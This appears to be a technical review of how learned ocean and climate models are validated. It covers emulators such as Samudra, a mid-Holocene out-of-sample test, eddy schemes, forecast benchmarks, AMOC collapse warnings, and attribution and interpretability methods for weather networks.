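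For the authority's culverts, the best available option would be an emulator of a physics-based model, trained on simulations that varied carbon dioxide and sea temperature independently. The planners should compare the emulator's heaviest daily rainfall with the original model's in a warm scenario kept out of training. They should repeat this with emulators of several different physics-based models, because those models disagree about future warming. They would still have to convert rainfall averaged over grid boxes about 100 kilometres wide into rainfall over one catchment. They would also need credible projections of future sea temperatures, because researchers supplied those temperatures in most of these experiments. A learned ocean model could supply them instead, but it would need separate tests.

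## Testing learned ocean models

A learned ocean model could supply the future sea temperatures that the river authority's planners need, using little computing power. Oceanographers also use learned models to forecast currents a few days ahead and to represent small eddies inside physics-based models. Models for all three uses are harder to validate than learned weather models.

### Why the ocean is harder to check

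Most measurements below the surface come from Argo, an array of nearly 4,000 robotic floats, an average of one for every 300-by-300-kilometre area of ocean. According to *XiHe* (2024), which introduced an early learned forecasting model, each float measures temperature and salinity down to about 2,000 metres every ten days. About half of the ocean's volume lies below that depth.

The deep ocean also changes very slowly, so a physics-based model may need hundreds of years to settle after it starts. Its drift during that time can get into training data. When Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024) built the emulator *Samudra*, they discarded the first 17 years of the simulation it imitates, because the simulated ocean was still cooling from a warm start. Some regions kept cooling after that.

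Much of the ocean's heat travels in eddies, swirling currents often about 100 kilometres across. A model with a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator) cannot represent them, and a quarter-degree grid captures them only partly. Coastlines are also difficult. Samudra fills land cells with zeros, so near a coast the network mixes real temperatures with placeholders. A one-degree cell is also far wider than the Strait of Gibraltar. Reviewers should therefore score coastal cells separately from the open ocean.

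### Ocean emulators and the warming trend

Samudra imitates OM4, a physics-based ocean model that takes winds and heating as inputs. Dheeshjith and colleagues trained Samudra on the years 1975–2014 and ran it for the next eight with the recorded surface conditions. Its average temperature was typically within 0.006°C of OM4's, and its El Niño index correlated with OM4's at 0.9. It also ran for 400 years without becoming unstable. But for the long runs the team repeated the surface conditions of 1990–2000, chosen because they put almost no net heat into the ocean, so these runs could not show how Samudra responds to warming.

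In the eight-year test, Samudra underestimated the temperature trend by 20–50% at most depths. As in the atmosphere, the trend is too small to affect the average error much, because OM4's ocean warmed by only about 0.008°C over the whole test. When the team added steadily increasing heat at the surface, Samudra warmed in plausible places but by too little.

They tried to fix this by giving the emulator the total heat received so far as an extra input. That version captured the global trend but became unstable after 50 years of climate-change conditions. Another version, which predicted changes in the ocean instead of its new state, also improved the trend but became unstable in long runs. Reviewers should require trend and stability results from the same version.

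Yuan, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *Samudra 2*, trace some of the original's faults to its loss function. Surface temperatures and currents vary so much that they dominate the squared error, and training neglects the nearly constant deep ocean. Patterns from the currents had leaked into Samudra's deep temperatures as bands with no physical cause. The new emulator has a wider network and gives more weight to quantities with small errors, up to 20 times as much. The team scored its global average temperature with

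R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − truth)² / Σ(truth − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that always repeats the average scores 0.

| Depth | Samudra, 1° grid | Samudra 2, 1° grid | Samudra 2, ¼° grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–700 m | 0.56 | 0.87 | at least 0.84 |
| 700–2,000 m | −16.29 | −1.60 | 0.01 |
| 2,000–7,000 m | −111.36 | −16.14 | −9.98 |

At the bottom of the ocean, the one-degree version's squared errors are still 17 times those of a constant prediction. Yuan and colleagues recommend the physics-based model for deep water. They removed the trend before scoring, so the table does not show whether Samudra 2's ocean warms at the right rate.

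The global scores don't show that the one-degree Samudra 2 did worse than the original Samudra in the deeper water of the Gulf Stream region. Between 700 and 2,000 metres there, the correlation between the emulator's map of where temperature varies most and the true map fell from 0.57 to −0.07, and the typical temperature error rose from 0.15 to 0.24°C.

A coupled emulator, which simulates the atmosphere and ocean together, could in principle produce the planners' sea temperatures by itself. But *SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on 150 years of simulated pre-industrial climate, in which carbon dioxide never rises. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) applies the same design to another climate model, again with no warming in the training data. Beucler and colleagues describe emulation under changing carbon dioxide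 as the next task, still under way. Matching the parent model would still not test an emulator against the real ocean, as *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026) acknowledges for its own.

### The mid-Holocene test

When an emulator fails in a warmer climate, the cause may be temperatures outside its training data or a faulty response to winds and heating. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) separated these causes using the mid-Holocene climate of 6,000 years ago. The Earth's orbit then distributed sunlight differently across seasons and latitudes, but ocean temperatures were close to pre-industrial ones. In the simulations they used, at most 0.01% of upper-ocean values in any region fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a run with rising carbon dioxide.

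The test had four steps:

1. Train an emulator similar to Samudra on 3,500 months of a pre-industrial simulation by CESM2, a physics-based climate model.
2. Run the emulator for 150 years with average pre-industrial winds, heating and sunlight, and again with mid-Holocene ones.
3. Subtract the first run from the second, and compare the difference over the last 25 years with the difference between CESM2's own simulations of the two climates.
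4. Repeat the test in reverse, with an emulator trained on the mid-Holocene.

Subel and Zanna scored only the top 1,000 metres because long-term trends in deeper water remain an unsolved problem. The table gives results for the emulator trained on the pre-industrial climate. The correlation measures whether warming and cooling occur in the right places, and the amplitude measures their strength.

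| Region | Pattern correlation | Amplitude, compared with CESM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 73% |
| Whole Pacific | 0.44 | 62% |
| Atlantic, top 150 m | 0.68 | 60% |
| Southern Ocean | 0.59 | 46% |
| Indian Ocean | 0.33 | 33% |

Over the full 1,000 metres of the Atlantic, the correlation was only 0.03, because the emulator missed the slow cooling that spread through the basin. On maps of the whole ocean, the correlation was 0.37 for the top 200 metres and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. The emulator trained on the mid-Holocene scored 0.52 and 0.30 at the same depths. The scores settled after about 75 years, so longer runs would not have helped. Adding the flow of fresh water at the surface as an input improved the results in some basins but worsened them in the Southern Ocean.

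The emulator was much better at reproducing seasonal changes. Its map of changes in the seasonal temperature range in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific had a correlation of 0.87 with CESM2's, although its changes were only about two-thirds as large.

Subel and Zanna also ran two baselines that received the surface conditions but not the state of the ocean. One was a linear formula applied separately to each column of water, and the other was a neural network with the emulator's design. In the tropical Pacific, the neural network baseline scored 0.77, above the emulator's 0.64. CESM2 had calculated the surface heating using its own ocean, so the heating already reflected part of the ocean response being predicted. The seasonal result is better evidence that the emulator had learned something about the ocean, because the baselines scored only 0.13 and 0.27 on it. The emulator also placed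 its Southern Ocean response at a more realistic depth than the baselines did. The response was centred at 442 metres in CESM2, 339 in the emulator, and 259 and 215 in the baselines.

The same comparison weakens a popular test, which is whether a model reproduces the El Niño index. The emulator's index matched CESM2's with a correlation above 0.98, but the linear formula reached 0.90. Samudra's good El Niño score also came from a run with the recorded winds and heating, so it is weak evidence of how the model works internally.

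The learned model's natural variability was too weak in places. The Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation, a slow swing in North Atlantic surface temperature, had roughly the right timing but was too small. Five runs of the learned model, started from different ocean states but given the same surface conditions every year, produced responses that differed by no more than 0.000006°C on average in any basin. The response in CESM2 varied by up to 0.045°C from one 25-year period to another. Part of this gap arises because CESM2's atmosphere was free to vary. Even so, a planner could learn nothing about uncertainty from the spread of such runs.

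The results also depended on when training stopped. Developers usually save a network after each *epoch*, one pass through the training data, and keep the version with the lowest error on held-out data from the same climate. Here that error did not reliably predict skill in the mid-Holocene. Two emulators trained on the pre-industrial climate had average Pacific correlations between 0.44 and 0.70 early in training. After roughly 50 epochs, these fell to 0.21 and 0.12, and the emulators' Atlantic correlations fell to about zero.

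Subel and Zanna therefore reported an earlier version. They could tell it was better only because they had the mid-Holocene answer. They disclose this, and they did not choose the best version for each region, but a developer without that answer might have picked a much worse emulator. Developers with several simulated climates could use one to decide when to stop training and keep another for the final test.

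An emulator with these results could be useful for quick experiments on the near-surface tropical ocean. It is unsuitable for estimating how much heat the ocean will store, because it missed slow changes below the surface even when temperatures were similar to those in its training data.

### Why eddy schemes can pass offline and fail online

A learned eddy scheme is a learned parameterisation that supplies the effect of eddies to a coarse-grid ocean model. Let u be the detailed currents, N(u) the rate of change that the equations give, and ⟨ ⟩ an average over a coarse grid cell. The coarse model needs the correction

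S = ⟨N(u)⟩ − N(⟨u⟩)

because averaging a calculation made on detailed currents gives a different answer from making the calculation on averaged currents. Researchers can compute S from a fine-grid simulation and train a network to predict it from ⟨u⟩.

An *offline test* gives the network snapshots from the fine-grid simulation and compares its predictions of S with the true values. Every snapshot is correct, even if the network's previous prediction was wrong. An *online test* runs the coarse model with the network inside it, so each prediction alters the currents that the network receives at the next step.

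Errors too small to affect an offline score can then accumulate. If a scheme wrongly added 1% to the currents' energy each day and nothing removed the excess, the currents would have almost 38 times their original energy after a year. The coarse model also has its own biases, so the network soon receives currents unlike those in its training data. And modellers may have tuned the existing formulas to make up for the missing eddies, in which case even a perfect S would correct the same error twice. Beucler and colleagues report that a learned scheme in the ICON atmosphere model helped only when its developers recalibrated it together with the older formulas.

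*Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025) shows progress in online testing. The researchers trained a scheme on a simulation with a 0.1-degree grid and ran it inside coarser models, where the scheme took about 10% of the running time. It was stable without tuning in a simple rectangular ocean and in the global OM4 model, partly because another formula in those models removes energy. In another idealised ocean, the researchers had to modify the scheme to keep it stable. "Stable" here means only that the model produced no invalid numbers, not that its climate was correct. The network in the offline analysis also had 2,051 parameters, while the one inside the ocean model had 623, so a reviewer should not assume that the offline scores apply to the version in use.

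*Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026) reports good offline skill for a scheme intended for the UK's Earth System Model, but leaves online testing to future work. *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure* (2026) concerns adjusting a neural scheme to improve an ocean model's average state and variability, which addresses the online problem directly. Before accepting any such scheme, a reviewer should ask for multi-decade runs with the learned scheme, with the existing formula and with neither, and compare all three with the fine-grid model.

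### Comparing forecasts with floats, drifters and satellites

Forecasts for the next few days are easier to validate, because observations soon arrive. The usual method, known as Class 4, interpolates each forecast to the place, depth and time of every observation. *A data-driven global ocean forecasting model with sub-daily and eddy-resolving resolution* (2025) checks temperature and salinity against Argo floats, currents against drifting buoys, and sea level against satellite altimeters. *OceanForecastBench* (2025) gives developers a common test with more than 100 million observations and five baseline systems, some of them physics-based.

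In *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts*, Zu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran three learned systems daily in the northwestern Pacific from January to April 2026 and examined forecasts up to seven days ahead. All three had nearly the same errors in the currents, between 0.21 and 0.235 metres per second. Skyocean had the smallest sea-level errors, but it uses satellite sea-level maps from the same provider as the test data, both in training and as the starting point for its forecasts.

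Two physical checks that need no observations separated the systems more clearly. Dense water should lie below lighter water. And away from the equator, large-scale currents should nearly balance the slope of the sea surface:

u = −(g/f) ∂η/∂y,  v = (g/f) ∂η/∂x

Here u and v are the eastward and northward currents, η is the height of the sea surface, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude.

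| System | Share of water with strongly unstable layers | Mismatch between currents and sea-surface slope (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Wenhai | 0.5% on day 1, 2.7% on day 7 | about 0.10 throughout |
| Skyocean | 1.0–1.5% | 0.176 on day 1, 0.138 on day 7 |
| ST-base | 3.3% on day 1, 2.6% on day 7 | 0.107–0.118 |

Skyocean had the best sea-level score but the worst balance. It forecasts departures from average sea level, so the team had to add an average from another product, which may explain some of the mismatch. But a comparison with SWOT, a newer satellite that measures finer detail, also showed that Skyocean's small-scale variations were much too weak, a sign of blurring. ST-base had larger errors at those scales but more realistic variations, which suggests that it put sharp eddies in slightly wrong places. ST-base would therefore be the better choice for a researcher counting eddies, though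 a rescue team that needs the current at one position might prefer neither model.

The comparison covers one region and four months, and Zu and colleagues did not score a physics-based forecast alongside the learned ones. Its results are stronger evidence for adding physical checks to Class 4 tests than for any ranking of the models.

Over longer periods, regional errors can cancel in a global total. *Neptune* (2026) reports 60-day forecasts whose total heat content correlates with the reference at 0.988 or higher. Yet the model slowly gains heat near the equator and loses it in strong currents such as the Gulf Stream and the Kuroshio.

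### Warnings of an Atlantic circulation collapse

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Many scientists worry that fresh water from melting ice and extra rain could make it collapse. Continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, and nobody has observed a collapse, so a machine-learning system designed to warn of one has no real example to train on or be tested against.

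Simulations can supply examples. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, used a model that divides the ocean into a few large boxes and calculates the strength of the circulation, q, as

q = λ[α(T_S − T_N) + β(S_N − S_S)]

T and S are temperature and salinity in the Southern Ocean and the northern Atlantic, and λ, α and β are constants. Fresh water lowers the northern salinity, S_N, which weakens the circulation. The weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which lowers S_N further. When the team increased the freshwater flow to 390,000 cubic metres per second over 200 years and added random fluctuations, the circulation collapsed in 21% of 20,000 simulations.

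In a similar scenario, the traditional warning signs, growing fluctuations and slower recovery from disturbances, had no skill 150 or 200 years before a collapse. A neural network trained on simulated histories did have skill, and about 100 years ahead it estimated clearly higher probabilities of collapse for runs that later collapsed than for the others. It also worked in many scenarios outside its training data, though less well when the fresh water increased quickly. Training on a wider range of scenarios reduced this weakness.

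This is good evidence that a network can find a signal the traditional signs miss, at least in this box model. Using the network on the real Atlantic would be much harder. It needs 200 years of data on circulation strength, about nine times the length of the direct record. The team also prepared each history by subtracting the average of all the simulations that did not collapse, but the real ocean has only one history. The test data came from the same box model as the training data, so both share any errors in how the model represents the Atlantic.

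Half of the histories in the main test ended in collapse, which makes alarms look more reliable than they might be in practice. Suppose a system catches 90% of collapses and gives a false alarm in 10% of stable cases. If half of all cases collapse, 90% of its alarms are correct, but that share falls to 32% if only 5% of cases collapse.

*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies another machine-learning method to sea-surface temperature and salinity, and predicts a critical transition before the middle of this century. The developers chose settings that minimised the method's prediction error, but small errors before a transition cannot confirm when the transition will come. Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that historical data leave too much uncertainty to predict such dates. Three of them also worked on the neural network trained with the box model. That work is consistent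 with their argument, because a method can succeed on long, clean simulations even when the real record is too short for it.

Developers could test a warning system much harder than they have so far. They could train it on one climate model and test it on full simulations from others, giving it only the kinds of measurements available for the real ocean, over periods no longer than the real records. The test should include many runs in which the circulation weakens and then recovers, because those are the most likely to cause false alarms. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) addresses the wider problem of how to measure the skill of tipping warnings. Records of abrupt changes in past climates might add a few real cases, although the evidence is indirect and the ice sheets were often very different from today's.

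Waiting for an observed collapse would defeat the purpose of early warnings, as their supporters can fairly argue. But a government can justify cutting emissions or paying for more ocean measurements without a predicted collapse date. It would need a date to decide, for example, when to rebuild its farming or heating systems for a colder climate, and no warning from a machine-learning model has yet passed a test that would support that decision.

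## Using explanation methods and knowing their limits

The tests described so far evaluate a learned model's outputs. Explanation methods are used to study how an output depends on the inputs or on parts of the network. Most of them produce an *attribution map*, which scores how much each input location contributed to one output. If the river authority's emulator forecast 90 mm of rain, the map might highlight a band of moist air over the Atlantic, which would probably reassure a hydrologist. But different methods can give different maps for the same forecast, and a map can look sensible even when the model has learned the wrong physics.

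### How the methods compute a map

These methods explain a single number f, such as the forecast rainfall in one catchment, in terms of the input values x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest is the *gradient*, or saliency:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gradient is the change in f per small change in input i. The software that trains a network can calculate it for every input in one backward pass. Meteorologists get the same information from a physics-based model with an *adjoint*, a companion program that works backwards from a forecast quantity to the starting conditions. Adjoints are hard to build and maintain, whereas a neural network's gradients take almost no extra work.

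A gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. On an unusually wet day, rainfall might be very sensitive to wind direction, but if the wind blew from its usual direction, it would not explain the extra rain. *Input × gradient* estimates the contribution by multiplying the gradient by the input's value. This is exact for a simple linear model but can fail for a curved relationship. If f = x² and x = 3, the gradient is 6 and the product is 18, twice the actual output of 9.

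*Integrated gradients* allow for the curve by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual one:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a reference of 0, the average gradient in the example is 3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct 9. The scores for all inputs add up to the network's output for the actual input minus its output for the reference.

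*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron k shares its relevance R among the neurons j that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ is the signal from neuron j multiplied by the weight of its connection to k. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 6 received 9 from one input and −3 from another. The basic rule assigns those inputs relevances of 9 and −3. A popular variant, α1β0, counts only positive signals, so it assigns them 6 and 0 and hides the opposing influence. This is a serious drawback in meteorology, where moist air may favour rain while sinking air suppresses it.

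*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. They average what an input adds to the output over all combinations of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the n inputs that excludes i. To calculate f(S), the software keeps the real values of the inputs in S and replaces the rest with reference values. Suppose a model predicts 10 mm of rain in reference conditions, 14 mm with only a warm sea added, 12 mm with only a strong wind, and 20 mm with both. The sea adds 4 mm without the wind and 8 mm with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 6 mm. The wind's is 4 mm, and together they account for the extra 10 mm.

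The number of combinations doubles with each input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so programs such as DeepSHAP approximate the answer. Many of the combinations are also physically impossible, such as January air over an August sea, and the network may produce odd outputs for them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet measured how much this distorts maps for realistic climate and weather models.

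### The reference point decides the question

Suppose a model multiplies sea temperature by a weight of 0.5, and the sea is at 20°C. The temperature's contribution is

w(x − x′) = 0.5 × (20 − 0) = 10

against a reference of 0°C, but 0.5 × (20 − 18) = 1 against a reference of 18°C. Both are correct. The first explains why the output differs from what the model would give for near-freezing water, and the second why it differs from the output for a sea at, say, its normal temperature for the month.

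Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters when explaining a neural network's output. They trained a network on 70 climate simulations to estimate the global average temperature, without natural fluctuations, from one year's temperature map. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C. The team then explained that estimate relative to four different baselines.

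| Reference | Network's output for the reference (°C) | Difference to explain (°C) | Where the largest contributions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 | 15.4 | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas and the Southern Ocean |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 | −2.6 | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

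In the comparison with 2025, the attribution map gave the tropical Pacific little weight, even though the region differed strongly between the two years. The network had apparently learned to ignore El Niño as a natural fluctuation. High latitudes also contributed little to the difference from 1850–1880, although they had warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. A reader who mistook the attribution map for a map of climate change would therefore overlook the Arctic's warming.

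Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same reference. A reviewer who gave them different references would be asking two different questions, and could mistake the difference in results for a disagreement between the methods. Input × gradient and LRP normally use a reference of zero, which the user doesn't choose. Developers often rescale their data so that zero means average, and these methods then automatically give a score of zero to any location with an average temperature. This hides cases where an average temperature mattered, for instance because it was too low to feed a storm.

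### Tests on problems with known answers

To find out whether a map is right, researchers need a problem in which they know each input's true contribution. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built one from a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature. Each map had 458 cells, and the temperatures in different cells were correlated as they are in the real ocean. The researchers gave every cell its own bent-line function C and added up the results:

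F = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

The true contribution of cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and explained its predictions for the other 100,000.

| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and a smoothed version of it | About 0 |
| Input × gradient | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion (setting one cell at a time to zero) | About 0.8 |
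| LRP, basic rule | About 0.8 |

The α1β0 version of LRP did worse than the basic rule and mixed up positive and negative contributions. In one example it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction, when the Atlantic had lowered it. Gradients may still be useful despite scoring near zero, because they measure sensitivity and the test measured contribution. Two of the four best methods, input × gradient and basic LRP, are mathematically the same in networks with the most common kind of neuron, so their agreement adds no evidence.

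The network explained more than 99% of the variation in F, yet even the best maps had a correlation of only about 0.8 with the truth. Some of the gap may come from the network, since it could predict the total well while getting individual cells wrong. The test was also easy in an important respect, because the contributions simply add up, whereas warm water and wind interact in the atmosphere.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, used a different approach that doesn't require a known true answer. They trained two networks to identify which decade a simulated temperature map came from, then scored explanation methods on five properties, where 0 means no better than a random explanation map and 1 is perfect. The results here are for the simpler network.

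| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input; the map should barely change | All methods scored 0.85–0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Hide the highest-scoring locations; the prediction should change | Input × gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP were best, at up to 0.6 |
| Randomisation | Scramble the network's parameters; the map should change | Gradient methods were best and α1β0 worst |
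| Complexity | The map should have a few strong features | Attribution methods were somewhat better than gradients |
| Localisation | The highest scores should fall in a region chosen beforehand | All methods scored low |

No explanation method performed best on every criterion, and the rankings for robustness, complexity and localisation changed with the network. For the year 2068, DeepSHAP and LRP assigned opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic when explaining the same prediction. Bommer and colleagues chose LRP with the basic rule for their own problem and advised adding a gradient method, because the two methods reveal different things.

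Faithfulness and randomisation are the most useful of these properties for a reviewer. A map that stays the same after someone scrambles the network cannot reveal much about what the network learned. Complexity is harder to justify, because a network that recognises global warming may use the whole globe, and a map that highlights only a few regions would then be misleading. Robustness is also harder to justify because, as Higgs and colleagues point out, the atmosphere sometimes responds strongly to a tiny disturbance, and a correct explanation should then change too.

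Faithfulness tests are practical for real forecasts. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) applies one to a model that predicts rain from radar images. The researchers deleted the parts of each image that an explanation method scored highest and measured how much the forecast worsened. Integrated gradients best identified the parts that mattered.

### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

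Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz system, three equations that meteorologists have studied since 1963 as a miniature of chaotic weather:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Because the equations are known, the team could calculate the true sensitivities and compare them with those of a neural network that imitated the system almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They also built a physical answer for each family of attribution methods. Each family's results agreed best with the answer built for it, which confirms that the methods measure different things.

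The network's explanations were often least accurate where its forecasts were best. In calm parts of the system, small errors hardly grow, so a network can get the sensitivities wrong and still forecast well. To forecast well in unstable parts, it has to learn which disturbances grow. A reviewer who checked explanations only on quiet days with good forecasts could therefore see the most misleading ones without recognizing them.

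*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on a simulated layer of fluid heated from below. The researchers trained four networks on the same simulations, and all four forecast the flow well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. They then used each network's gradients to calculate how the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead depended on the starting state, and compared the results with those from an adjoint of the original simulation.

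| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | Error in sensitivities, relative to the adjoint | Similarity of pattern (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

Three of the four networks did worse than a map of zeros, which would have an error of exactly 1. Swin Transformer's forecasts were nearly as good as the best network's over those 20 steps, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the network with the least accurate forecasts.

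The explanation method's maps correctly described networks that had learned the wrong dependencies. When Chen and colleagues made small changes to the starting state and reran each network, it responded much as its gradients predicted. Those errors in the networks would matter to the reservoir operators, who run 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If the emulator responds wrongly to those differences, the spread of its forecasts will also be wrong.

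Results from full weather models are mixed. In the studies that Higgs and colleagues review, Baño-Medina and colleagues compared sensitivities from the learned model SFNO with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model for Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe in 2010. Both sets linked the storm's strength to the same narrow filament of moist air, though SFNO's map was smoother. Tian and colleagues got worse results from GraphCast. Its sensitivities lacked the expected upstream structure, remained partly fixed at the location of the disturbance and were about ten times too large for moisture. The hybrid model NeuralGCM had noise between vertical levels. Accuracy scores had not revealed these faults, even though GraphCast's forecasts are among the most thoroughly tested of any learned model.

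These studies used different models and weather, so their results don't justify ranking SFNO above GraphCast. An adjoint from one physics-based model is also an imperfect standard for judging another model with its own grid and variables. But the choice of grid is unlikely to explain a tenfold error.

Gradients can also help developers find the source of a forecast error. Vonich and Hakim used them to adjust GraphCast's starting conditions, which come from ERA5, and cut its ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Higgs and colleagues see this as a way to expose errors in ERA5. The adjustments may partly correct such errors, but they could also be compensating for GraphCast's own. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) combines gradient maps with a direct check, in which the researchers nudge the predicted weather in one area towards the reanalysis. If the rest of the forecast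 then improves, the error probably came from that area.

For a model trained directly on observations, developers can trace a forecast back to individual instruments. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) shows which satellite readings influenced the forecast temperature at Kerguelen, a remote island group in the southern Indian Ocean. According to Higgs and colleagues, the patterns were physically coherent and the instruments were ranked sensibly, although GraphDOP has no built-in physics. The main practical obstacle is the computing power required. *GeoXplain* (2026) draws attribution maps on demand for the large weather model Aurora, but the calculations may need a graphics processor or a computing cluster.

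### Looking inside GraphCast

An attribution map relates outputs to inputs and leaves the network's interior unexplained. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to identify what the interior represents. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied it to GraphCast using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity v at each point of GraphCast's internal grid as a combination of a few patterns:

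v ≈ Wα + b

The columns of W are the patterns, called features, and almost all the numbers in α must be zero. In the version they examined most closely, at most 32 of 4,096 features could be active at any one point.

Some features followed recognisable weather. One marked tropical cyclones in all the main ocean basins, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. When the researchers strengthened or weakened this feature inside GraphCast, the forecast storm strengthened or weakened with it. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that GraphCast uses the feature. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that they have shown only a correlation for the ice, and the seasons alone could produce much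 of it.

They also found features that followed GraphCast's own grid instead of the weather. These may be harmless, or they may mean that the forecast for a storm depends slightly on where the storm falls on the grid. A developer could test this by shifting the grid and running the forecast again.

An F1 score of 0.48 means many errors, and a feature that marks a cyclone's position may be unrelated to its strength, which is harder for learned models to forecast. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) therefore compares GraphCast's features with cyclone position, intensity and pressure structure separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that interpretability methods have not yet been used extensively on weather models. These methods are useful for suggesting tests, but a reviewer could not yet rely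 on them to accept or reject a model.

### Ocean circulation regimes

One of the best uses of explanation methods in oceanography began with labels with physical meaning. Sonnewald and Lguensat (2021), in *Revealing the Impact of Global Heating on North Atlantic Circulation Using Transparent Machine Learning*, asked why the North Atlantic circulation weakens in climate models. Answering this directly requires detailed calculations of the forces on the water, which few modelling centres save.

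The researchers first used a clustering algorithm to divide a simulated ocean into regimes according to which terms balance in the equation for the rotation of the water column, such as the twisting force of the wind and the pressure on a sloping sea floor. They then trained a neural network to recognise the regimes from ocean depth, sea level and wind stress, which are much easier to obtain. Finally, they used LRP to see which inputs the network relied on in each place, and compared the results with theory.

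In a climate simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide, the network's regimes showed that deep water was forming in different areas, and that the Gulf Stream had shifted north and the North Atlantic Current east. Oceanographers can examine each of these changes with an equation they already trust. An attribution map for a network that predicted only the strength of the circulation would have given them much less to check. Still, the theory supports the method best in the climate that supplied the labels. For a much warmer ocean, a reviewer should also calculate the forces directly in at least one simulation and check whether the regimes match.

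The original network could be wrong without giving any warning. In a follow-up, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022) replaced its fixed parameters with probability distributions, so that it gives a range of answers for each location. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* measures the uncertainty by the entropy of the regime probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two regimes are equally likely, H is 1. If one has a probability of 98%, H is 0.14. Low entropy shows only that the network is confident, and it could be confident and wrong in conditions unlike the training data. The team applied both LRP and Shapley values and compared the results with theory. Places where the two explanations differed became candidates for further physical study, which is a sensible way to use disagreement.

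### Tracing errors to components

Climate scientists usually expect more from a physics-based model than a map of which inputs mattered. When it goes wrong, they try to find the faulty part. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that learned models should meet the same expectation. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

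- *Instrumental understanding* is knowing how well the model performs on a test.
- *Statistical understanding* is knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which is what attribution maps provide.
- *Component-level understanding* is being able to name the part of the model that causes a success or a failure.

Atmosphere models in 1995 implied that the ocean carried heat north in the Southern Hemisphere, which was the wrong direction. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that clouds caused the error, and they got the correct direction when they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed values. More recently, the climate model CESM2 became unstable when scientists used it to simulate the last ice age. The problem disappeared when they went back to an older version of its cloud formula, and they found that the new version had the wrong concentrations of cloud particles.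 An attribution map could have shown that clouds mattered, but it would not have identified the formula to repair.

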